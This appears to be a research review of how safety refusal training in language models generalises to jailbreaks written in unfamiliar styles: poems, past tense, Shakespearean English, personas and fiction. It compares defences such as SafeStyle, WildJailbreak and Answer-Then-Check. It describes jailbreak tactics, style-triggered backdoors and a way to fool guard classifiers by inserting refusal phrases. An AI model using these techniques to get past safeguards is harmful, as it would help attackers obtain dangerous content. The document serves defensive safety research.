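Kim and colleagues attribute the uneven results to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a surface feature that happened to predict the right answer in training. On this account, Llama learned to refuse after a distinctive phrase that introduces a method, instead of learning to recognize a harmful sentence in progress. The phrase that introduces an example was a poor signal because it is so common in harmless text.

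Models can learn such shortcuts from little data. Kim and Kim fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 256 harmful requests whose answers explained the problem without a stock refusal. They then chose a word and added a refusal sentence only to answers whose requests contained it, about 51 answers per word. When the word was "shoot", the model's compliance with harmless questions containing it fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance on questions about drugs and killing changed by no more than two points. "Steal" and "drug" produced similar drops of 12 and 10 points. The effects are modest, with 50 questions per word, but the requests were the same in every version, so the placement of the refusal sentence must account for most of the difference.

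Repeating the same wording across answers also seems to increase over-refusal. When Kim and Kim opened every explanation with the same thank-you, which had nothing to do with safety, compliance with the safe questions in XSTest dropped from 71% to 44%, close to the rate with a stock refusal. With fifteen different refusal sentences, compliance was 55%. The past-tense experiment used a single stock refusal throughout, which may have contributed to its high over-refusal.

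Models that classify text can pick up similar shortcuts. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined guard models, which check conversations for harmful content. In two of the guard models' training datasets, answers containing a refusal phrase were almost always labeled "unharmful". Adding such a phrase to a harmful answer could then change a guard model's classification to harmless.

Cue learning doesn't fully explain Llama's improvement, however. Its refusals improved more on complete questions than on unfinished ones, even though the complete questions contained none of the trained cues. They also improved on the numbered-step cue, which had no training examples. The fine-tuning must have strengthened refusals more generally, either by improving the recognition of harm or by making the model more cautious overall. Testing the fine-tuned model on harmless prompts would help distinguish these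 explanations, but the study reports no such test. Kim and colleagues suggest that refusing in mid-sentence conflicts with the model's pretraining, which rewards coherent text. That would explain why the benefit was greater where the model could begin a new sentence.

### Small datasets, LoRA and unfamiliar refusals

The transfer might have been poor because there were only a thousand training examples. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence on this in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*. They trained Llama 3.1 base models to refuse plain harmful requests, using either 800 or 5,000 such requests along with helpful examples, and then tested the models on several jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

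| Model and jailbreak | ASR, 800 harmful requests (%) | ASR, 5,000 harmful requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, past tense | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| 8B, persuasion | 84.0 | 92.0 |
| 8B, prompts shared online | 31.5 | 45.5 |
| 70B, past tense | 69.0 | 40.0 |
| 70B, persuasion | 86.0 | 72.0 |
| 70B, prompts shared online | 55.0 | 70.0 |

More data helped against past-tense requests but made both models more vulnerable to jailbreak prompts that users had shared online. This may be partly because the larger set had twelve times as many helpful examples but only about six times as many refusals. Changing the answers had a bigger and more consistent effect. When Wang and colleagues used the larger set but trained the 8B model to reason about each request before refusing, its ASR was 17% on past-tense requests and 44% on persuasion. A small dataset can also be enough with the right kind of answer. *Reasoned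 Safety Alignment* (2025) reports strong robustness from 500 examples in which the model drafts an answer and then checks it for safety.

The refusal-trained models had some ability to refuse the unfamiliar requests. When Wang and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each past-tense request and scored only the safest one, the 8B model's ASR dropped from 50% to 20%. They conclude that the model had already learned enough to refuse but did not do so reliably. Some of the safe answers may simply have been unhelpful, so the drop probably overstates how much the model had learned.

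LoRA, the fine-tuning method that Kim and colleagues used, might also contribute to poor transfer. It leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones, which might restrict what the model can learn. But Wang and colleagues updated all the weights of their 8B model and still found poor transfer, so it can occur without LoRA. The 70B model, trained with LoRA, did worse than the 8B model on all three jailbreaks in the table after training on 800 harmful requests, but better on two of the three after training on 5,000. Because the models also differ in size, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA.

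The layout of the training prompts is a more plausible cause. They had labels for the instruction and the response, which the test prompts apparently lacked. The refusals Llama learned may depend partly on that layout, just as a model might learn to refuse poems only when they follow a familiar introduction. Running the same test prompts in both layouts would take little work and would show whether the layout is the cause.

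Kim and colleagues attribute the failure on Qwen3-4B to an unfamiliar style of refusal. They say Qwen normally reinterprets a harmful request in a safe way, so training it to refuse abruptly conflicted with its usual behavior. Yet in their sample outputs, Qwen3-4B answers a complete harmful question with an ordinary apology and refusal, much like those in the training data. The decline in the quality of its text suggests that the fine-tuning may have damaged the model more generally. Training a second copy on refusals written by Qwen itself would test their explanation.

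A defense can transfer well to jailbreaks even when its training data contains none. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defense that selects and rescales attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Trained on plain harmful requests alone, it rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, compared with 96.58% when the training data also included hand-written jailbreaks and optimized strings of characters. Over-refusal was about 10% in both cases. This defense changes the model differently from ordinary refusal training, so adding more plain refusals to that training may not work as well.

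### Harmless wording in harmful examples

A model that learns a shortcut can also refuse harmless requests that contain the learned cue. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured this by removing the harmful part of each request in a refusal dataset. For example, a request about stealing documents from an office cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. An uncensored Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of these harmless versions before safety training. After training on only the harmful requests and refusals, it refused all the harmless versions. When the training also included ordinary harmless instructions, it still refused 71% of them, along with 45% of loose paraphrases that dropped many of the original details. The harmless versions shared both topics and phrases with the harmful ones, so the model may have been reacting to either.

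The team then replaced about 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 harmless examples built from the leftover wording. Refusals of grade-school math problems fell from 95.8% to 1.0%, and refusals on OR-Bench-Hard from 99.9% to 59.2%. The attack success rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which is unreliable, but counting errors alone are unlikely to explain differences this large. If the same holds for literary forms, a developer who adds harmful ballads to the refusal data should also add harmless ballads with helpful answers.

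## Safety examples rewritten in a matching style

In style augmentation, developers use a model to rewrite their existing safety examples in other styles before training. This takes less work than collecting new harmful requests in every literary form. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed test of this approach so far, using a method called SafeStyle.

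SafeStyle is for developers who fine-tune a chat model on harmless examples in a particular style, such as news stories or legal documents. This fine-tuning can make the model more likely to answer harmful requests written in that style.

### Style patterns in ordinary jailbreak benchmarks

Many requests in jailbreak benchmarks combine a harmful aim with a phrase about the form of the answer, such as "create a list of". Xiao and colleagues call this phrase a style pattern, and they call the accompanying increase in attack success rate (ASR) "ASR inflation". To measure it, they had GPT-4o shorten each request in seven benchmarks to a phrase stating its harmful aim, using only words from the original. They then ran the resulting 2,134 requests, each with and without its style pattern, on 36 models from seven families.

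Of the 36 models, 32 had a higher ASR on the full requests. Mistral's models had the largest increases, while the Llama and Gemma models had small increases or decreases. The size and release date of a model made no clear difference.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that benchmarks overstate how often models comply with the harmful aim alone. But users normally write whole requests, so the higher figure may be more realistic. Shortening a request can also remove the question it contained. In one of their examples, a question about how to kill a person became "Kill a person", which is no longer a request for information. A model might give a vague and harmless reply to such a phrase simply because the phrase is unclear.

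A smaller experiment partly addresses this problem. It added instructions asking for each of six styles to 50 harmful phrases. Averaged over the 36 models, asking for Shakespearean English raised the ASR by 28.7 percentage points, a news story by 13.4, a poem by 10.2, a legal document by 5.1, code by 3.5 and a list by 1.5. Every style was compared with the same bare phrases, so the loss of the request cannot explain why some styles had much more effect than others. Asking for a poem raised the ASR on only 19 of the 36 models, compared with 31 for Shakespearean English.

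Two further findings, both only correlations, suggest that models may have learned to associate familiar kinds of instruction with harmless requests. Models that gave more attention to the style pattern than to the harmful phrase tended to show more ASR inflation, with a rank correlation of 0.456. In the OLMo family, whose instruction-tuning data is public, the style patterns that led to harmful answers shared more two-word phrases with that data than other patterns did.

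### Harmless fine-tuning in one style

Xiao and colleagues tested this explanation, which they call superficial style alignment, by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. They prepared several versions of these instructions. For example, a request to explain the role of analytics in marketing could become a request for a list or a poem explaining it. They then tested each fine-tuned model on the 2,134 harmful requests, rewritten in the same ways.

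Every version raised the ASR, but the increase was much larger when the harmful requests had the same style as the training data. A model fine-tuned on harmless poem requests became especially likely to answer harmful poem requests. Training on lists had the broadest effect, raising the ASR somewhat in other styles too. The effect was smallest after training on the original instructions, whose styles varied. Replacing part of the poem or list data with instructions that had no style pattern prevented most of the increase. It made little difference whether the style instruction came at the beginning or the end of the request. Later runs with news stories and legal documents gave similar results.

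The model seems to have linked harmlessness with the kind of text requested more than with the exact wording. After the team fine-tuned it on harmless instructions that began "Create a list to", the ASR rose considerably even on harmful requests that asked for a list in other words. The increase was much smaller when the training and test requests shared only the opening word "create".

### Style transfer in earlier research

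Researchers had already found that irrelevant differences in style could affect a text classifier's output. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) used style transfer, which rewrites a text in another style while trying to keep its meaning. Their automatic system rewrote sentences in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible, romantic poetry, song lyrics or tweets. They tried new versions until a classifier gave the wrong answer, up to a limit of 50 queries.

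On movie reviews, this succeeded for 91% to 96% of the sentences, depending on the classifier. On hate speech, it succeeded for only 31% to 59%, perhaps because abusive words are a strong signal and hard to replace in a paraphrase. However, human raters judged that only 49.5% of a sample of the successful movie-review rewrites still expressed the original sentiment, so the classifier's new answer may have been correct for the rest.

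Qi and colleagues also used style to plant a backdoor, which makes a model give an answer chosen by the attacker when a hidden trigger appears. They rewrote some of the training reviews in a biblical style and labeled them all as positive. The resulting classifier labeled 94.7% of negative reviews in that style as positive, while its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell only from 91.7% to 88.6%. Pan, Zhang and colleagues built a similar style-triggered backdoor. Xiao and colleagues compare superficial style alignment to a backdoor that arises by accident. If every poem request in the training data gets a helpful answer, asking for a poem can itself trigger compliance.

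Qi and colleagues suggested defending classifiers by adding style-transferred examples to the training data (style augmentation) or by changing the style of each input before it reaches the classifier. Panda and Rai later tried the second idea on language models by having GPT-4.1 rewrite emotional prompts in a neutral tone. Researchers had long used methods similar to style augmentation for images, but *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024) found surprisingly few applications to text.

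### How SafeStyle works

SafeStyle adds a small number of harmful requests and refusals to the fine-tuning data, after rewriting them to match its style. For a dataset with many styles, the procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4o separates the style pattern in each harmless instruction from the content.
2. The developer samples ten two-word phrases from these patterns, with common phrases more likely to be chosen.
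3. GPT-4o rewrites 50 safety examples so that each contains one or more of the phrases.
4. The developer mixes the 50 examples into the harmless data and fine-tunes the model as usual.

When all the data is in one known style, the first two steps are unnecessary. In the poem experiment, for instance, both the harmless instructions and the safety examples began "Write a poem to".

The safety examples came from an existing dataset of 2,000 harmful instructions paired with refusals written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The main experiments used 50 of them for every 10,000 harmless instructions, or about 0.5% of the data. More safety examples lowered the attack success rate further but made the model's answers to harmless requests somewhat worse.

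The method probably works because the 50 examples break the link between style and harmlessness. The 10,000 harmless instructions also matter because they teach the model to keep answering most requests for a poem. SafeStyle has two hundred harmless poem requests for each harmful one, so it should cause less of the over-refusal that Xue and colleagues found after training without closely matched harmless examples.

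### Results for poems and Shakespearean English

The main experiment compared SafeStyle with five other defenses on three models. The most informative comparison is with the same kind of safety data left in its original, varied styles. Another defense, Constrained, limits how much fine-tuning can change the first few tokens of the model's answers. The table gives changes in percentage points relative to the model before fine-tuning, on requests in the style used for training.

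| Model and defense | ASR, poem | Win rate, poem | ASR, Shakespearean | Win rate, Shakespearean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, none | +29.1 | +11.4 | −6.0 | +12.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, unmatched examples | +8.0 | +12.1 | −13.7 | +6.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Constrained | +0.1 | +10.0 | −0.5 | +6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, SafeStyle | −5.2 | +13.0 | −50.5 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | +39.4 | +16.8 | +13.2 | +2.1 |
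| Llama 3.1 8B, unmatched examples | +16.6 | +16.9 | −6.9 | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Constrained | +0.6 | +12.2 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SafeStyle | −1.5 | +16.6 | −34.0 | +3.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B, none | +28.2 | +10.9 | +16.0 | +2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, unmatched examples | +19.4 | +10.4 | +11.2 | +3.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Constrained | +0.2 | +7.8 | +26.7 | +2.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B, SafeStyle | −0.6 | +8.9 | −10.5 | +3.0 |

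The win rate is how often GPT-4o, acting as a judge, picks the model's answer to a harmless request over GPT-4o's own answer, after correcting for length. A larger increase means the model learned more of the style the developer wanted.

Without a defense, fine-tuning on harmless poem requests raised the ASR on harmful ones by 28 to 39 points. Unmatched safety examples prevented part of the increase, and SafeStyle prevented all of it. SafeStyle was the only defense to do so on all three models, as Xiao and colleagues emphasize, but Constrained came within 0.6 points of the original ASR each time. The main disadvantage of Constrained in the poem setting was that the harmless poems improved less.

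Another defense, Paraphrase, also rewrites safety examples to resemble the fine-tuning data, but it left increases of 6.6, 22.4 and 14.8 points. It did no better than unmatched examples on Llama and only slightly better on the other two models. Rewriting safety examples is therefore not enough by itself, and how they are rewritten seems to matter.

The results for Shakespearean English are different because these models were already vulnerable to it. SafeStyle lowered Qwen's ASR by 50.5 points, so the original ASR must have been at least 50.5%. SafeStyle reduced the ASR well below its original level on all three models, so the method can do more than repair damage from fine-tuning. Constrained kept Qwen and Llama close to their original ASR, which is little help when that ASR is high. On Gemma, Constrained raised the ASR by 26.7 points, more than fine-tuning with no defense did.

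SafeStyle reduced answer quality only slightly in most cases. The largest reduction was on Qwen, where harmless Shakespearean answers improved by 6.5 points instead of 12.2. Safety examples without the matching style reduced quality by almost the same amount, so matching the style was probably not the reason. On Llama and Gemma, Shakespearean answers improved slightly more with SafeStyle than with no defense.

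Two specialized safety classifiers, used as alternative judges on Llama, gave similar results for poems. ASR fell by 2.7 or 1.9 points with SafeStyle, depending on the classifier, and rose by about 21 points with unmatched examples. These changes alone don't show how safe the final models were. A model whose ASR falls by 10 points may still answer many harmful requests, and a model that returns to its original ASR keeps whatever weakness it began with.

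The win rate also measures over-refusal only indirectly. It would fall if the model began to refuse ordinary requests for poems, but it could stay high while the model refused to write harmless murder ballads or war poems. Xiao and colleagues included the unsafe questions from XSTest in their harmful set but did not report how often the fine-tuned models refused the safe ones.

Matching the style mattered less when the fine-tuning data was more varied. When models were fine-tuned on Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 instructions in many styles, SafeStyle lowered ASR by less than one point compared with unmatched examples for every model. With Alpaca's full set of 52,000 instructions, the difference ranged from 1.2 points for Gemma to 5.8 for Qwen. These tests used the original harmful requests, with no added style.

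### Protection against other styles

The clearest evidence on whether safety examples in one style protect against requests in another comes from a preliminary experiment on Llama. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 10,000 harmless poem requests and added 50 safety examples in one style at a time. Only the poem-style examples fully preserved the model's safety on harmful poem requests. Examples in Shakespearean English, presumably the closest other style to verse, were not enough. Matching the style mattered less for a model fine-tuned on lists, where examples in other styles and examples with no style pattern also reduced the attack success rate.

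We can use the main results to roughly estimate the transfer fraction, which is the share of matched training's protection that a model gets without matched training. The base attack success rate (ASR) comes from the model fine-tuned with no defense, and the other two rates come from training with unmatched safety examples and training with SafeStyle.

| Style | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
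|---|---|---|---|
| List | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Code | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Legal document | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| News story | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Poem | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Shakespearean English | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

On Llama, unmatched examples gave almost all the protection of matched ones for lists, but only a little over half for poems. Shakespearean English had the lowest fraction on every model. These figures measure transfer from ordinary safety data to each style, and do not show whether safety examples written as poems protect against requests in Shakespearean English, or the reverse. A few of the unmatched examples may have asked for lists or other forms in the table. Gemma's fractions for lists and code are especially uncertain because fine-tuning raised its ASR by only a few points in those styles.

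Xiao and colleagues also report that SafeStyle is robust to styles absent from training. They fine-tuned Llama on either news stories or legal documents and averaged the change in ASR over six styles. After training on news stories, the average fell by 1.6 points with SafeStyle and 1.0 with unmatched safety examples. After training on legal documents, it fell by 1.5 and 0.9 points, so SafeStyle's advantage was only 0.6 points in both cases.

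The six styles also appear to include the one used for training, where SafeStyle had a large advantage. In the main results for news stories, the ASR fell by 8.2 points with SafeStyle and rose by 4.5 with unmatched examples. That 12.7-point difference would by itself contribute 2.1 points to the difference between the six-style averages, more than SafeStyle's whole advantage. Removing the trained style leaves an average fall of 0.3 points for SafeStyle and 2.1 for unmatched examples. For legal documents, the corresponding falls are 0.1 and 3.0 points.

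These results suggest that unmatched examples protected better against the five other styles, but the two sets of results may not be comparable. By the same calculation, the ASR of the news model with no defense fell by an average of 4.9 points on the other styles, which conflicts with the earlier finding that harmless fine-tuning raised the ASR on every style tested. The study also doesn't explain why undefended training on legal documents raised the ASR on the original harmful requests by 52.3 points, while training on news stories raised it by only 0.8. Separate results for each style would help resolve these discrepancies.

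The averages suggest that a developer can fine-tune Llama on news or legal text with SafeStyle without making it less safe overall. They don't show that safety examples in one style protect against harmful requests in another better than ordinary safety examples do. Neither experiment included training on poems.

*When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize* (2026) reports poor transfer between language games, a more artificial setting in which a fixed rule transforms the text of a request. Models fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests in one game failed to refuse them in games with slightly different rules. Text in a language game can be much harder to read than a poem, so refusals may transfer more easily between literary forms.

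### Full literary rewrites

SafeStyle's styles are short instructions to answer in a certain form, and the harmful request follows in plain words. In the study by Bisconti and colleagues, by contrast, the requests themselves were poems. SafeStyle trains a model to refuse a plainly stated harmful request for a poem, but not to recognize a harmful request written as a poem.

The difference probably matters, because Sorokoletova and colleagues attribute the success of poetic jailbreaks to a buildup of unusual features and replaced words. Putting "Write a poem to" before a harmful phrase adds very few unusual features and leaves in place the words that reveal the harm. The SafeStyle tests were also easier because the harmful test requests opened with the same phrase as the safety examples. Xiao and colleagues showed that the weakness also appears when a request for a list is worded differently,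 but they did not test whether SafeStyle still protects against such requests.

Panda and Rai's work on emotional tones suggests how much harder full rewrites can be to defend against than templates. They compared prompts made by inserting each harmful request into a fixed template with prompts that GPT-4.1 had rewritten throughout. On HarmBench, the templates raised the ASR of Llama 3.3 70B by 13 points, and the rewrites raised it by more than 50. The rewrites had a higher ASR than the templates on 15 of the 16 models. A defense tested only on templates could therefore seem much stronger than it is.

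Some 2026 studies use more varied safety training. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann et al., 2026) tested 16 models on 100 harmful requests written in eight grammatical forms, including commands, questions and conditional sentences. Every model was more vulnerable to some other form than to commands, and conditional sentences were the worst. When an attack counted as successful if any of ten answers was harmful, the increase in ASR over commands ranged from 15 to 71 percentage points. The paper also found that commands were overrepresented in three public post-training datasets. Training on more varied grammar reduced the ASR on the worst form from 85% to 8% without harming general abilities. This is stronger evidence for covering many forms in training than for transfer to forms left out, and changing a command to a conditional sentence alters it far less than turning it into a ballad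 does.

The training data in *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) includes a request closer to literature, in which the user asks for a crime film monologue with realistic details of a fraud. The training answer analyzes the harmful aim and how the film is supposed to disguise it, then refuses. The request goes well beyond a phrase like "Write a poem to" because it sets up a character and a scene, but it is still written in ordinary prose and only asks for a screenplay.

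No published study appears to have applied style augmentation to full literary rewrites and then tested the model on a form left out of training. A model could produce the rewrites automatically, but checking them would take more effort. About half of the successful movie-review rewrites in the study by Qi and colleagues no longer expressed the original sentiment, and a harmful request could similarly lose its harmful meaning when a model turns it into a poem. Training a model to refuse that poem would teach it to refuse harmless verse.

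## Refusal data that covers many kinds of jailbreak

A model that has learned to refuse harmful questions in the past tense may still answer them when they are rewritten as a screenplay, and SafeStyle's safety examples seem to protect a model mainly against harmful requests in the style they match. A developer could instead train on so many kinds of jailbreak that a new one is likely to resemble something the model already refuses.

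### How researchers built WildJailbreak

WildJailbreak is a public dataset of 262,000 prompts with responses. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) based it on tactics that ordinary chatbot users had tried. They took about 16,850 prompts from two public collections of conversations, keeping those that a moderation filter had flagged and that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. The team read about 200 of these prompts and named 35 tactics. They then used GPT-4 to find these tactics in all the prompts and name any new ones. This yielded about 105,000 uses of a tactic, which the team grouped into 5,688 clusters by similarity of definition.

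GPT-4 and Mixtral rewrote plain harmful requests into training examples, using two to seven randomly chosen tactics at a time. One filter discarded rewrites that had drifted from the original request, and another discarded those that were no longer harmful enough.

The team also rewrote harmless requests to look like jailbreaks. In one, the user sets up a code and some loosened rules, then asks why left-handed people might face discrimination. The dataset has about 83,000 harmful jailbreaks, 79,000 harmless lookalikes, and 50,000 each of plain harmful and plain harmless requests.

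Several of the 35 tactics are literary or close to it. Users put a request into a play script or a conversation, turned the exchange into a game, gave the model a character to play, or surrounded the request with a detailed story. None of the 35 uses verse, although an example of another tactic casts the model as a lyricist. Some of the thousands of clusters that GPT-4 found may involve verse. Each training prompt mixes several tactics, so a script may also contain an evil persona and an order to ignore the rules, and a model could learn to refuse such a prompt without learning anything about scripts.

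### Plain requests, jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on different parts of WildJailbreak, together with 300,000 general instructions from which they had removed refusals. They tested the models on plain harmful requests from HarmBench, new WildJailbreak prompts, and "Do Anything Now" prompts, which people had written and shared online to make a model play an unrestricted character.

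| Safety data added | ASR, plain requests (%) | ASR, Do Anything Now (%) | ASR, WildJailbreak (%) | Harmless lookalikes refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
| Plain requests, harmful and harmless | 1.9 | 43.7 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| Harmful jailbreaks only | 32.1 | 44.3 | 1.0 | 54.8 |
| Jailbreaks, harmful and harmless | 20.8 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| All four types | 3.1 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

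Plain refusal data did little against WildJailbreak prompts, with a transfer fraction of about 0.19 compared with training on all four types. Training on jailbreaks and their harmless lookalikes transferred better to plain requests, giving about 0.68 of the protection.

The Do Anything Now results are the best evidence in this experiment on whether training on more types of data helps against prompts from another source. Training on all four types reduced the attack success rate from 66.0% to 14.0%, far more than training on plain requests alone did. But this shows transfer only to similar prompts, because the training data included unrestricted characters of the same kind.

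A model trained only on harmful jailbreaks refused more than half of the harmless lookalikes, as one would expect. Unexpectedly, adding lookalikes to the training data lowered the ASR on Do Anything Now prompts from 44.3% to 16.0%. The first model may have learned to refuse the peculiar style of machine-written jailbreaks, which the Do Anything Now prompts shared online lack. Training on harmless prompts in the same style would force a model to consider the request itself. The second model may also have had more training data, so the comparison doesn't settle the cause.

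Training data does not always need to cover many kinds of jailbreak. The *AttentionSwitch* defense worked well after training on plain harmful requests alone, and also after training on a single kind of jailbreak. On average, it rejected 98.32% of attacks after training on hand-written jailbreaks and 97.18% after training on optimized strings of characters. Both rates were slightly higher than after training on all three sources together.

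### More kinds of attack, or checking the answer first

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* combines broad training data with a different response format, called Answer-Then-Check. The model first summarizes the answer it would give in one to five sentences, then checks the summary against a set of safety policies, and then answers or refuses. The user sees only the final answer or refusal. The idea is that when a jailbreak disguises a harmful request, the harm is easier to recognize in the planned answer.

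The training set, ReSA, has about 80,000 examples. About 63,000 come from WildJailbreak, and the rest use three other attacks. PAIR has one model revise a prompt until a second model complies with it, PAP uses persuasion, and GPTFuzzer produces variations on hand-written templates. An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, compared three ways of training Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives the ASR according to the HarmBench classifier. None of the training sets contained TAP, ReNeLLM or DeepInception attacks.

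| Training | TAP (%) | ReNeLLM (%) | DeepInception (%) | GPTFuzzer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 73.8 | 28.8 | 62.9 |
| WildJailbreak with ordinary responses, 262,000 examples | 52.1 | 24.3 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| WildJailbreak with Answer-Then-Check, 63,000 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 0.6 | 24.9 |
| Wider mix with Answer-Then-Check, 80,000 | 9.9 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 4.2 |

The second and third rows show the effect of checking, since both models were trained on WildJailbreak. Checking reduced the ASR by 31 percentage points on TAP and 17 on ReNeLLM, with a quarter as many examples. The last two rows show the effect of variety. The wider mix reduced the ASR by another 11 points on TAP and 4 on ReNeLLM, which removed more than half of the remaining successes.

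ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and places it inside a hypothetical scenario, is a fairer test of variety than TAP. TAP searches a tree of possible rewrites and closely resembles PAIR, which is already in the wider mix. DeepInception is the closest to literature because it puts the request inside several layers of fiction. However, training on WildJailbreak alone had already brought its ASR close to zero, so the wider mix had almost nothing left to improve.

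The wider mix also had 17,000 more examples, so variety and size changed together. Size probably matters less, since only 500 examples gave strong results. The ablation also has no model trained on the wider mix with ordinary refusals. This is a harder problem, because without that model we can't tell whether variety helps only a model that checks its answers.

With WildJailbreak alone, checking raised GPTFuzzer's ASR from 0.6% to 24.9%, which contradicts the study's statement that checking did better than ordinary responses on every attack. The wider mix reduced the ASR to 4.2%, but that mix included 355 harmful GPTFuzzer prompts, so the improvement is not evidence of transfer. The figures also depend on the judge. Judged by Llama Guard, another safety classifier, the best model in the table had an ASR of 14.4% on TAP and 15.3% on ReNeLLM.

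Checking may help mostly because the model reasons about safety, and less because it drafts an answer first. The team also trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same wider mix to analyze the request itself instead of a draft answer. That version had an ASR of 15.3% on PAIR prompts written for a different model and 4.5% on PAP, compared with 10.2% and 3.2% for Answer-Then-Check. Both attacks were in the training data, so these results don't show whether drafting helps more against unfamiliar attacks.

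Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, also found a large benefit from training a model to explain its refusals. On prompts in various writing styles, Llama 2 7B had an ASR of 31.9% after ordinary safety fine-tuning and 11.3% after fine-tuning with written reasoning. However, the ASRs on the unmodified prompts were higher, at 43.9% and 14.1%. Reasoning made the model refuse more harmful requests in general, but these results don't show that it fixed a weakness to changes in style.

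Checking a draft could help with literary forms because the summary is in plain prose even when the request is a poem or asks for a screenplay, so the check works on text that looks more like ordinary safety data. But a summary can leave out the harm. In one GPTFuzzer prompt, a pirate character had to solve a "riddle" about sabotaging an aircraft. The model's summary mentioned a creative solution and the value of teamwork, and it passed the check. The answer was harmless nonsense, but a more capable model might have written something useful to an attacker.

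Training on the full ReSA mix did not increase over-refusal on XSTest. Qwen2.5 7B refused 5.6% of the safe questions before this training and 3.6% after it. Checking made answers to math problems take about a third longer.

### How much depends on the pretraining run

Even broad refusal data leaves gaps. Developers may try to fill them by finding prompts that break one model and adding those prompts to the next model's training data. This works best if the same kinds of prompt break both models. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested how far this holds for models that differ only in the randomness of their training, in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*.

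They used 25 collections of pretraining data, which they call data recipes. For each recipe, an earlier project had pretrained three one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the data. The team gave every model the same instruction and safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. The safety data included WildJailbreak and two other public datasets.

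Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. Its vulnerability to a prompt was the share of coherent answers that a judge model did not classify as refusals. Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the vulnerabilities of each pair of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

| What two models share | Correlation | Same best attack template (%) |
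|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 67 |
| The same data, different pretraining runs | 0.811 | 27 |
| Neither | 0.779 | not given |

Two copies of one pretrained model had almost the same weaknesses. Pretraining again on the same data lowered the correlation between models' weaknesses far more than changing the data used after pretraining did. This held for all 25 recipes, and also at two smaller model sizes for one of them.

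The seed itself mattered little. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, models from the three runs had an average correlation of only 0.844. Small numerical differences in the graphics processors' calculations apparently changed the course of training. A model's vulnerability to 50 randomly chosen prompts was enough to identify its pretraining run among 75 candidates 98% of the time.

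The choice of pretraining data explained 49% of the variation in how often the models failed to refuse, on average, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the examples in later training.

For the three models of one recipe, the team also replaced the safety data in the first stage of training after pretraining with other public datasets. Sharing a pretraining run then raised the correlation by 0.178, compared with 0.175 under the original data, so the effect isn't specific to WildJailbreak and the datasets used with it. This comparison measures how closely models agree, so it doesn't show which safety data made them safer.

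The results suggest that a list of weaknesses found in one model is an incomplete guide to the next model's, even if the developer changes nothing on purpose. Of the prompts that broke one model at least nine times in ten, 75.0% did the same to a copy from the same pretraining run, and 60.9% did so to a model from another run on the same data. Still, a correlation of 0.811 is high, and the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked 93% as often on a model from another run. Most weaknesses are shared, so adding common kinds of jailbreak to the refusal data should help later models too.

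Refusal data that covers a template may also fail to stop some harmful requests written in it. Each prompt in one set combined one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 templates. When the team removed the average effect of every template and every request, leaving only the effect of each particular combination, the advantage of sharing a pretraining run grew from 0.210 to 0.525. So models from different runs disagreed most about which requests got through in which templates. If literary forms behave the same way, a model could refuse most harmful requests written as ballads but answer a few, and a second model could answer different ones.

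The study also gives reason for caution about leave-one-form-out tests. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed in 2.2% of comparisons with a copy from the same pretraining run, but in 25.3% of comparisons with a model from another run. A similar difference between haiku and diaries might therefore be due more to the pretrained model than to the two forms.

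These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and their safety training left many gaps. The judge also missed many refusals. It put average vulnerability at 52.8%, which a check against human labels lowered to 27.8%. But the human labels showed a similar difference between pairs of models in a sample of 1,200 answers, so the judge's errors probably don't explain the main result.

### Trick questions as training data

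Breadth can also come from training data that contains no jailbreaks. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, trained models on 72,000 "cunning" questions based on posts from Ruozhiba, a Chinese online forum known for absurd questions with a hidden catch. One question of this kind is whether to drive or walk to a car wash 50 meters away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, although the short distance makes walking seem sensible.

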